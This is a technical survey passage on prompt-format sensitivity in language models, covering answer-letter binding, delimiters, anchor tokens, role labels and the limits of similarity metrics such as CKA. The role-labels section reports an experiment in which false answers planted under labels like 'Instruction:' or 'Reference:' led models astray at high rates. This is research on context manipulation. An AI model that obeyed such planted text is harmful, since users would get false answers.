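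With m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model that leans only slightly towards the course (θ = 0.1) has p = 0.88 when the pull favours the course and p = 0.27 when the pull opposes it. If θ is 0.9, the two probabilities are above 0.99 and about 0.95, so the pull has little effect when the model's preference is strong. A paraphrase could likewise flip the answer without changing which option the model prefers. If the new wording only narrows the preferred option's lead, a constant bias towards another letter may be enough to outweigh it.

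To remove the labels altogether, Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words, and other models classified the replies. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of replies and never gave one opposite classifications. Within each model, the decisions correlated strongly with the numerical ratings (a median of 0.87 across settings), and equally strongly with the yes-or-no answers once averaging had cancelled the surface pulls. A fairly stable judgment seems to lie behind many of the unstable labels. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show where in the network the pull arises.

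Not every preference for one option comes from how a model attaches the answer letter. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42 even when the labels and their order were balanced. When Huang replaced the whole question instead of only the verb, the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero. The preference therefore depended on the question's wording, which a faulty link between option and letter would not explain.

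### Training models to bind

Models learn to bind answer letters to options during training, sometimes suddenly. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions of the base Olmo 7B model on their colour task, which asks questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while some of these versions were still weak on harder benchmarks. The right letter's lead over the others kept growing afterwards, so a small bias should be less likely to change the answers of later versions.

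Developers also train for the skill directly. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue and colleagues (2024) argue that better binding reduces selection errors. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model partly on synthetic examples meant to get it to answer multiple-choice questions from what it already knows. They combined these examples with a large amount of other training data, including MMLU's own training questions, so their effect is hard to isolate.

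Fine-tuning also reduced the ternary model Cloe's share of A answers from 98.6% to 48.4%. A more even spread of letters is necessary for good binding but doesn't demonstrate it, because a model that picked letters at random would also spread its answers evenly. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* therefore drops the letters and scores the probability of each option's text.

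A model that already does well on multiple-choice questions may gain little from training on more of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a smaller model on another 100 billion tokens, of which 1 billion were synthetic multiple-choice questions with worked answers. MMLU accuracy rose from 77.22% to 77.51%, and scores on competition mathematics also rose. The new questions taught facts and reasoning as well as the format, so even the small gain on MMLU may have nothing to do with how well the model attaches letters to answers.

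### How many errors binding can explain

Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, once by the letter of the answer and once by its text. Their scores allow a rough estimate.

| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model can identify a small share of answers that it can't express as letters. It also failed an artificial test that only required it to find the option containing a given token. If a model can identify a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The model's 32% accuracy when scored by text gives a k of about 9%. Picking letters at random would get three-quarters of those answers wrong, or 7% of all questions. Since the model got 74% of the questions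 wrong by letter, failure to bind answers to letters would account for roughly a tenth of its errors. This estimate assumes that scoring by text measures knowledge fairly, but option wording also affects those scores. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher by letter than by text, so there is no sign that binding reduced its accuracy overall.

Wiegreffe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In their colour task, all the models could always write the right colour, so any error with letters had to come from the multiple-choice format. Many models made almost no errors on this task, even with unusual labels, but did far worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. Most of their errors on those benchmarks must therefore have a cause other than the format. But the colour task is the easiest case for binding an option to its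 letter, because the right option is clear. On harder questions, the leading letter was often only slightly ahead, even in correct answers, so a bias that is harmless on colours could change the answer.

Neither estimate concerns paraphrase flips, and binding can't explain flips in answers that have no labels. Faghih and colleagues found frequent conflicts on short factual questions and school mathematics, where the models wrote their answers freely, and Venkatesh's apple-counting example has no options either. Binding is a more plausible explanation for flips that follow a change in labels or option order. Paraphrasing only the question leaves the options and letters the same, so the new wording would have to disturb the link between them indirectly or narrow the chosen option's lead. Wong and colleagues did not measure how many errors come from binding, and no one has yet run their probes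 on pairs of paraphrases that flip. If binding were at fault in such a pair, the winning option would be in the same position in both runs and only the letter would differ.

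## How delimiters, punctuation and label words carry information

In the multiple-choice experiments, a probe could predict whether an option was correct from the state at the line break that ends it. The line break is the first position that can attend to the whole option, so its state can summarise the option by the middle layers, even though a line break has no meaning of its own. Later tokens can then get this information in one step instead of attending to every word. Delimiters, punctuation marks and label words that work like this are called anchor tokens.

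The formula for attention shows why the choice of delimiter could matter. A head at position i gives each position j up to i the weight

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

where q and k are the query and key vectors, d is their number of dimensions, and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights. A different delimiter starts from a different embedding, so its query, key and value all change. If its new key lowers q_i·k_j / √d by 2, its weight relative to any other position falls by a factor of e², or about 7. A later token then receives much less of what the delimiter has collected.

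A format change that alters the answer this way acts through routing. The request is the same, but information moves differently between positions. A format change can also alter what the prompt appears to mean, for example when a new character or label suggests a different boundary between examples.

### Label words in worked examples

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that contain worked examples. A prompt for judging film reviews might include one positive and one negative review, each written as "Review: … Sentiment:" followed by the label word "Positive" or "Negative", and then end with a new review and "Sentiment:". Wang and colleagues propose that shallow layers gather information about each example at its label word, and that deep layers move it to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. They tested this on four text classification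 tasks with GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers), and repeated several experiments with GPT-J (6 billion).

To find the important connections, they gave each pair of positions in a layer the score

I = |Σ_h A_h · ∂L/∂A_h|

where A_h is the attention weight between the two positions in head h, and L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. The score estimates how much the loss would change if those weights fell to zero. In shallow layers, the connections from an example's text to its label word scored high, and those from the label words to the last position scored low. In deep layers, the connections to the last position dominated.

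To test the gathering step, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to any earlier token in five layers and checked how often the model's answer stayed the same. Doing this in the first five layers changed the output considerably, but doing it in the last five changed almost nothing. Isolating random other words also had little effect, so the change came from isolating the label words in particular.

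For one news item, the blocked model still ranked "World" above the other topic labels, but its most probable next tokens were a line break, "The" and "Google". The normal model's were "World", "Technology" and "Politics". Label words may therefore carry information about what kind of answer the prompt requires, as well as which answer fits.

The evidence for the reading step was at first only a correlation. In deep layers, the label word that received more attention from the last position tended to be the one the model chose. Wang and colleagues then learned a multiplier for the attention to each label word, leaving the prompt and the model's parameters unchanged. Adjusting the attention to these few positions raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. They fitted the multipliers on four extra labelled examples per class. Putting those examples in the prompt instead lowered average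 accuracy to 46.9%.

In another experiment, GPT-J received the stored hidden states of the label words and of formatting tokens such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:" in place of the worked examples. It scored 55.6%, close to its 56.8% with the full examples. With only the text of those tokens, it scored 40.8%, so the states must have carried information from the examples.

Other words also carry some of that information. The best of 20 random sets of them, combined with the formatting tokens, gave 52.3%. The label words were also inadequate without the formatting tokens, because the model then tended to predict common words such as "the". Altering the formatting could therefore change the prediction even if every label word stayed the same.

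### Attention sinks

A token that receives a lot of attention doesn't necessarily carry much information. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token of the text. Xiao and colleagues (2023) called such tokens attention sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so its state contains nothing about the rest of the prompt.

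*SepLLM* (2024) saves memory by compressing each segment of text into its separator, which acts as an anchor. StreamingLLM, an earlier method by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the first few tokens, which act as sinks, and the most recent ones. When one relevant sentence is hidden in a long text, SepLLM can usually retrieve it and StreamingLLM can't, so separators can evidently hold content that sinks lack. However, a model that learned to work with compressed segments during training may store more in its separators than an ordinary model does.

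An anchor and a sink can receive equally large attention weights, so researchers can't distinguish them by the weights alone. They have to change or remove the token's state and measure how the answer changes.

### Removing punctuation

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether punctuation tokens were necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), a 24-layer DeepSeek model and a Gemma model. They fine-tuned all three to answer short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with true, false or unknown. They then set hidden states to zero after one layer at a time, either at the full stops and question mark or at all the other tokens. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's layers, but in only one of DeepSeek's and none of Gemma's.

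Much of the GPT-2 result may have little to do with punctuation. In the example above, the question mark is the last token, from which a language model normally predicts the answer, so any token there would be necessary in late layers. The results for full stops are more informative. Zeroing them lowered accuracy in layers 0 to 4, and keeping only the full stops was enough in layer 7.

Zeroing also has side effects, because a vector of zeros is unlike the states a model normally processes. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its state. It fell as the researchers restored the states of more words while leaving the full stops at zero. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the extra words dilute the question mark. Whatever the reason, the drop shows that accuracy in these tests depends on more than how much information is left.

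Copying a state from another problem avoids replacing it with zeros. In one example, the first problem begins "Dave is nice." and the second begins "Ben is purple." Chauhan and colleagues copied the state at the first full stop from the second problem into the first, then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the copied sentence about 60% of the time at layer 4, and about 20% at other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma barely responded. When they copied the states at the sentence's words instead, the method stopped working at around the same depth in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the sentence's content moves to the full stop in the early layers of these two models, but the Gemma result shows that this isn't a general rule.

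In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much context a single token carries. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's hidden states. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and small words such as "the" and worst from nouns. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the state at almost any position determines the whole text before it, so tokens must differ in how easily the trained copy can extract that text.

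They also tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with tokens deleted. Deleting all punctuation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where relevant facts are scattered through a text of up to 4,000 tokens. The larger loss on long texts fits the idea that punctuation helps to store context. But deletion can also change the meaning, for example by removing a decimal point. And a small loss doesn't show that a comma carried little information, because the next word can carry the same information when the comma is missing.

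### Thirty delimiters between examples

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of delimiters, varies only the character between the worked examples in a prompt, using 29 symbols and the line break. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on MMLU, then the percentage-point gap between the best and worst delimiters on three benchmarks. All the models are instruction-tuned.

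| Model | Lowest on MMLU | Highest on MMLU | Gap, MMLU | Gap, ARC-Challenge | Gap, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing parenthesis) | 80.2% (!) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

(The paper's full results give Qwen 40.05% with a dollar sign, which would widen its MMLU gap to 25.0 points.)

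On MMLU, the scores vary across the whole set of delimiters, but on other benchmarks a single character can produce most of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the delimiters, but 65.0% with the question mark. On ARC-Challenge, it scored between 59.2% and 61.8% with every delimiter except the line break, which gave 69.7%.

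Su and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether scale makes models more robust, though they conclude that it doesn't. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was more sensitive than the 8-billion one on CommonsenseQA but slightly less sensitive on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. The exclamation mark, which was best for three of the four open models, gave GPT-4o its third-lowest score.

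The delimiter can matter even more when the model must learn a task from the examples. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to sort by purpose, the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless codes such as "class_00". Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. A space also doesn't mark where an example ends, so the choice of delimiter could affect accuracy through meaning as well as routing.

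### How much of the gap comes from the test

Su and colleagues appear to have scored the open models by log-likelihood, the method that Hua and colleagues blame for much apparent prompt sensitivity. GPT-4o's interface didn't provide log probabilities, so they scored its written answers instead. The evaluation software's own rule failed to read these answers correctly, so they extracted the chosen letter with a new text-matching rule. Some of GPT-4o's low scores could therefore reflect answers that the new rule also missed.

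The reported settings for the open models also remove the space that the software normally puts between "Answer:" and the answer. All 30 versions of the prompt were therefore unusual in another way, which may have made the models more sensitive to the delimiter.

To test whether training could reduce sensitivity to delimiters, Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on instruction data in two ways, once with the usual line break in the chat template and once with randomly varying delimiters in its place. They found no consistent improvement from the random delimiters. But the model trained with the line break scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 delimiters, so there was almost no sensitivity left to remove. The model trained with random delimiters scored between 54.3% and 56.5%.

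On MMLU, both versions of this 3-billion-parameter model also scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama did with its best delimiter. On CommonsenseQA, the version with ordinary fine-tuning scored 72.9% to 75.1%, compared with 22.3% to 51.4% for the larger model. The larger model almost certainly contains at least as much knowledge, so the test must often have failed to elicit it. Su and colleagues don't report scores for the 3-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the model was already robust or ordinary fine-tuning made it so.

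### Naming the delimiter

Su and colleagues also named the delimiter in the prompt by adding the line "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by X". This raised average accuracy on all three benchmarks for all three models tested. The gains on CommonsenseQA were 27.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.6 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Those two gains may not come from naming the delimiter. For CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, the researchers added the whole line, including the description of the prompt as containing questions with answers, and didn't test it without the delimiter's name. The MMLU prompts normally begin with a similar description, so that comparison better isolates the effect of naming the delimiter. Average accuracy on MMLU rose by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and just under 3 for each Llama model.

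The choice of delimiter can matter just as much when the average is higher. Naming the delimiter narrowed Qwen's gap on MMLU to 15.7 points but hardly changed the gaps for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which were 17.5 and 16.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, the gap for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model widened from 29.1 to 46.4 points. Qwen's improvement suggests that part of its difficulty was working out how the prompt was organised, which is a matter of meaning.

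### Whether attention explains the differences

To look for a mechanism, Su and colleagues used a dictionary lookup task, in which the model has to find a key in the prompt and return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They report that using a line break instead of a space raised the correct key's attention score, relative to the other keys, by 25%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, t = 15.59).

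However, Su and colleagues computed these scores by feature ablation, which removes or replaces part of the input and measures how much the output changes. The scores therefore measure how strongly the output depends on the correct key, not the attention weights on it. If the model answers correctly more often with line breaks, its output should depend more on that key, whatever the cause. The result is consistent with better routing, but because they didn't change the attention itself, it doesn't establish that routing caused the higher accuracy.

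Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a similar lookup task with long random strings as keys and values. Replacing the hyphens within the strings with ampersands reduced the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 81.0% to 10.2%. The model has to match and copy the delimiters as part of the strings, so it could have failed at copying rather than at finding the right key.

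In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy tended to be lower with delimiters that split the prompt into more tokens (a correlation of −0.82). Token count can't explain the results for LLaMA-2, because its tokenizer encodes each of the delimiters as a single token, so the prompt's length stays the same. Chen and colleagues also tested whether common tokens work better than rare ones in a model whose fine-tuning data is public, and found no clear relationship.

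They then examined how the last token distributes its attention in the last layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention was more even across the prompt when the strings had hyphens than when they were plain text, and the model was also more accurate with hyphens. In LLaMA-2-7B, plain text gave both the more even attention and the higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for choosing delimiters automatically:

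balance = 1 − 2|μ − 0.5|

where μ is the average position of the attention, from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last. The score has a flaw. A model that puts half its attention on the first token and half on the last has μ = 0.5 and a perfect score, although this is the very pattern that Chen and colleagues want to avoid.

Delimiters chosen this way made LLaMA-2-7B nearly 30% more accurate at answering questions from ten documents, averaged over different positions of the relevant document. On LongBench-v2, a benchmark of 503 questions about long texts, the gains were 0.2 to 1.0 points, or at most about five questions. Like Su and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measured attention but didn't intervene on it.

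### Markers between sentences

If delimiters help a model to collect information, adding clear ones might improve its answers. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) put a marker, usually "seg" in angle brackets, after every sentence of the prompt and used worked examples to get the model to do the same in its answers. Qwen2-7B gained 12.5 points on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, and 7.7 on school mathematics. Llama-3-8B gained 6.8 and 2.5 points on the same tests. The larger models they tested, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, mostly gained less, and Qwen2.5-72B lost 0.2 points on MMLU.

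Markers at the ends of sentences helped more than the same number of markers in random places, which helped a little. Markers at regular intervals worked best when they were 32 to 64 tokens apart, about the length of the sentences in the data, and often did harm when they were four or eight tokens apart.

The type of marker mattered too. Tags in angle brackets and a row of four hash signs improved results on all three benchmarks, whereas the ordinary words "and" and "seg" often worsened them. Line breaks and full stops gave mixed results. The marker that works best has almost no meaning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a word's meaning can make it look like part of the content, so the model has to work out whether it is a boundary.

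The markers received more attention than ordinary tokens or natural punctuation, but this would be true whether they acted as anchors or sinks. Liu and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. Part of the benefit may also come from how the model writes its answer. After fine-tuning with markers, Llama-3-8B improved by about one point on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning, but lost 0.7 points when it was scored only on the probabilities of the answer letters. The gains on DROP are better evidence that markers help a model process the prompt, because the models answered those questions without writing out their reasoning.

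### Role labels

A label such as "Reference:" or "Example:" also separates parts of a prompt, but unlike a hash sign it has a meaning. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) added a false statement of the form "The answer is (B)" to 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only the label in front of it. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

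| Model | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

With "Reference:", GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 80.2% of the time. Without the false statement, it had answered 85.4% of the questions correctly.

The models presumably respond to what the labels mean. A reference is supposed to bear on the question, while an example may concern a different question, so a model can reasonably ignore the example. Changing the label is therefore more like changing the prompt's framing than its format, and in some cases it arguably changes the request.

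Results with nested labels support this explanation. When "Reference:" appeared inside an "Example:" frame, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 28.2% of the time, far less than with "Reference:" alone. With "Instruction:" inside the same frame, it did so 5.8% of the time. If each label triggered a fixed response, the inner one should have kept more of its effect. The labels also mattered less when the model had to work out the answer itself. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted a false answer presented as a previous solution.

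Llama-3-8B gave the false answer 88.4% of the time after the invented label "Zorple:", more often than after "Instruction:" or no label, so the meaning of the label doesn't explain every result. A word followed by a colon may be enough to make this model give the next statement more weight.

In Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues also measured the log probability of the false option minus that of the correct one before the model wrote anything. The average was 9.2 after "Instruction:" and −5.7 after "Example:". This difference of 14.9 means the odds of the false option over the correct one were about three million times higher after "Instruction:". The logit lens gave a similar ordering of the labels. The model's preference had therefore changed before it began to write, but the study doesn't identify the heads or layers responsible.

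### Meaning or routing

Explanations based on meaning and routing are compatible, because a change in meaning has to change the flow of information somewhere in the model to affect the answer. For "Example:" to make a model ignore a statement, the model must use that statement differently when processing later tokens. The question is whether the routing changes because of what a label or character conveys, or for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as an unfamiliar key vector or a different number of tokens.

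Role labels seem to act mainly through meaning. For single-character delimiters, routing is the more plausible explanation for much of the effect, since an ampersand and an exclamation mark are equally irrelevant to the content of a school science question. *Label Words are Anchors* uses attention multipliers to show that a change in routing can change answers when the text stays the same. But none of these studies has traced a change of answer caused by a delimiter to a particular change in attention. To test for this, a researcher could use two delimiters that each take up one token, so that the prompts line up position by position, and then impose the attention weights from the successful run on the failed one. If the right answer returned, routing would be the cause.

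Paraphrasing a question usually leaves its line breaks and labels in place and changes the words they summarise. The direct effect of swapping delimiters therefore can't explain answer flips between such paraphrases, though the new wording may still change what information the anchor tokens collect.

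## What similarity scores can and cannot show

The view that middle layers absorb differences in wording rests mainly on cosine similarity, while the view that differences grow with depth rests mainly on Euclidean distance. The same hidden states can support both. For two states a and b with an angle θ between them,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2|a| |b| cos θ

so the distance depends on the lengths of the states, which cosine similarity ignores, as well as on the angle.

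Two paraphrases can converge by cosine similarity while moving apart by distance. Suppose their states have length 1 at an early layer and are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and the distance between them is 1.0. At a later layer, both states have length 50 and the angle has narrowed to 20 degrees. The cosine similarity has risen to 0.94, but the distance has also risen, to 17.4, because the states are longer.

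### Growth in vector length

Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because every layer adds a vector to the residual stream. The sum of 32 vectors of equal length is about 5.7 times as long as each one if they are at right angles to one another, and 32 times as long if they all point the same way. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports exponential growth in token representations with depth.

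A state's length has little direct effect on the model's answer. In most current models, each layer works on a rescaled copy of the state, and the model rescales the final state again before applying the output matrix. But length does affect how far later layers can turn the state. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns it by 27 degrees, but adding the same vector at right angles to a state of length 50 turns it by only 6. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues found such high similarity between neighbouring layers.

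*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* tests whether the growth in distance is related to meaning by comparing distances between meaningful prompts, between unrelated prompts, and between strings of random tokens. Raw distance generally increased with depth in all three groups, mostly because the state vectors got longer. Differences between topics became visible only with centered cosine distance, which subtracts the average state before comparing directions.

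Growing distances between paraphrases are weak evidence that a model treats them as increasingly different, because random strings also move apart. This caveat applies to the distances Liu and Chu measured, but not to their upper limit on the change in log probability, which doesn't depend on scale.

### Directions that all states share

Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, but it can be high for unrelated prompts if all hidden states have a large component in common. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, because their dot product is 9 and each has length √10. Subtracting the shared component (3, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

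*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that such shared components are large in real models. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, the states of two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, a pair that scores 0.95 is less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random words from the other scores at that layer.

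Subtracting a baseline is a good first step, but the results are hard to compare across layers. Suppose each state consists of a shared vector of length c and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two states have a cosine of ρ, the whole states have

cos = (c² + ρ) / (c² + 1)

With c = 3, unrelated prompts (ρ = 0) score 0.90 and paraphrases with ρ = 0.8 score 0.98, a difference of 0.08. With c = 10, the scores are 0.990 and 0.998, and the difference falls to 0.008, although the individual parts are as similar as before. Dividing the difference by one minus the unrelated prompts' score gives 0.8 in both cases.

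This affects the translation curves from Wu and colleagues, in which matching pairs scored higher than non-matching ones, by the widest margin in the middle layers. If the shared component grows towards the output, as it does in GPT-2, that margin would shrink in the later layers even if translations stayed just as close.

Baselines also differ between models. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the average cosine distance between hidden states in LLaMA, Qwen and other model families. Models whose states were more spread out tended to have lower perplexity, which means they predicted text better. A better model may give paraphrases a lower raw cosine similarity simply because it gives all pairs a lower one, so each model needs its own baseline.

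### A few coordinates can decide the score

The shared component can be concentrated in very few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contribution of each coordinate,

cos = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| |b|)

and averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99%.

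These coordinates also determined which pairs looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. In these layers, the similarity score mostly reflected coordinates that hardly affected the output. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

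Subtracting the average state doesn't always solve the problem. If one coordinate has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, while the others vary by about 1, centering leaves that coordinate with typical values of plus or minus 50, which still outweigh the rest. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, centering alone brought no improvement for this reason. Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

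z = (x − μ) / σ

After standardization, cosine similarity agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. The apparent loss of meaning in late layers therefore came largely from the measure. The test used single words and small models, so it doesn't show that the late drop in similarity between translations has the same cause, but it is a reason to check that drop with standardized states before attributing it to the model.

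Standardization gives a coordinate that contains mostly noise the same weight as one the model relies on. It also requires a large and varied sample, since a few paraphrases of one question can't provide reliable estimates of μ and σ for thousands of coordinates.

### Measuring differences through the output matrix

Cosine similarity also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In many transformers, the final rescaling step multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. If a developer made one of these numbers ten times larger and divided the matching column of the output matrix by ten, every logit would stay the same. But the rescaled states (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, would become (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. Two models that always give identical answers can therefore have very different cosine similarities for the same prompts.

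*Beyond Scalars* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring a difference between states according to its effect on the logits. For a difference v and an output matrix W, the measure is

|v|_W = |Wv|

In the example above, the smaller column cancels the larger coordinate, so the measure doesn't change. It also reflects behaviour better than raw distance does, because even a large difference has no effect on it if the output matrix maps that direction to zero.

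This measure is still an imperfect guide to whether the model's answer will flip. It adds up logit changes across the entire vocabulary, most of which don't affect the choice between two answers. It also counts an equal change in every logit, even though that doesn't change the probabilities. At intermediate layers, it can miss information for the same reason the logit lens can.

### Comparing whole sets of prompts

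CKA and RSA compare two sets of states, such as a model's states for 100 questions and its states for paraphrases of those questions. A high score means that the questions are arranged similarly relative to one another in both sets.

To compute linear CKA, a researcher puts the states for the first wording in the rows of a matrix X and those for the second in the rows of Y, with the same question in the same row, and subtracts each column's average. Then

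CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. An equivalent recipe is to make a table of the dot products between all pairs of questions for each wording. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Kornblith and colleagues introduced this use of it for neural networks in 2019.

RSA, which came from neuroscience, uses distances instead of dot products. If D_A(i, j) is the distance between questions i and j in wording A, and D_B(i, j) is the distance in wording B, then

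RSA = the correlation between D_A(i, j) and D_B(i, j) over all pairs i < j

A hypothetical model illustrates what the two scores leave out. Its states have only two coordinates, and it answers yes when the first is positive. The table gives its states for three questions in an original wording and three rewordings. The first rewording adds (−3, 0) to every state, the second rotates every state by 90 degrees, and the third swaps the states of questions 1 and 2.

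| | Original | Shifted | Rotated | Questions 1 and 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (2, 1) yes | (−1, 1) no | (−1, 2) no | (−1, 1) no |
| Question 2 | (−1, 1) no | (−4, 1) no | (−1, −1) no | (2, 1) yes |
| Question 3 | (−1, −2) no | (−4, −2) no | (2, −1) yes | (−1, −2) no |
| Average cosine with original | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.12 |
| CKA with original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| RSA with original | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

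The first rewording shifts every state by the same amount, roughly as a new template might. This flips the answer to question 1, but CKA stays at 1 because centering removes the shift, and RSA stays at 1 because the distances between questions don't change. Rotating the states flips two of the three answers and also leaves both scores at 1. The states keep the same arrangement relative to one another, but the output matrix doesn't rotate with them, so the answers change.

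In the last column, the model completely confuses two questions. CKA is still 0.7, which many readers would take as moderate agreement, while RSA is −0.5.

Part of the reason for the high CKA is the small number of questions. For two sets of unrelated random vectors with d independent and equally variable coordinates, CKA with n prompts comes out at roughly

d / (d + n)

With 4,096 coordinates and 100 prompts, the expected CKA score is 0.98 even for unrelated states. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) mention that Davari and colleagues studied CKA's sensitivity to the sample and its distribution in 2022, and that Murphy and colleagues corrected its small-sample bias in 2024. A simpler check is to shuffle the rows of one of the two matrices being compared and recompute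 the score. If the shuffled score is almost as high as the original, the original is little evidence that the states are similar.

One unusual prompt can also dominate the score. Adding a fourth question to the example, with the state (100, 0) in both wordings, raises CKA between the original and the version with two questions swapped from 0.7 to 0.998, and RSA from −0.5 to 0.999. The states for questions 1 and 2 are still swapped, but the distance between them is small compared with their distance from the fourth.

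### CKA applied to system prompts

A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the user's message, such as "You are a physics professor at MIT." Usama and Chang used CKA to measure how much 20 such prompts change the processing of 100 queries in 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The query is the same with and without the system prompt, so they could match its tokens one by one, and each row of X and Y represents a token. They computed CKA between the two sets of states, averaged it over the queries, and reported the share of layers where it fell below 0.95.

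In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this share averaged 50.3% for prompts that assign a personality or role, 44.5% for those that specify a format, and 26.2% for those that specify a field of expertise. It was 7.3% for safety instructions, close to the 4.9% for minimal prompts such as "Respond to the user."

Linear probes gave a different result. Usama and Chang subtracted the state without the system prompt from the state with it, and trained a probe to identify the type of prompt from the difference. The probe was right at least 85% of the time at every layer of all 14 models, compared with 21% by chance. They conclude that models encode a safety instruction, but that it has only a shallow effect on what the models do.

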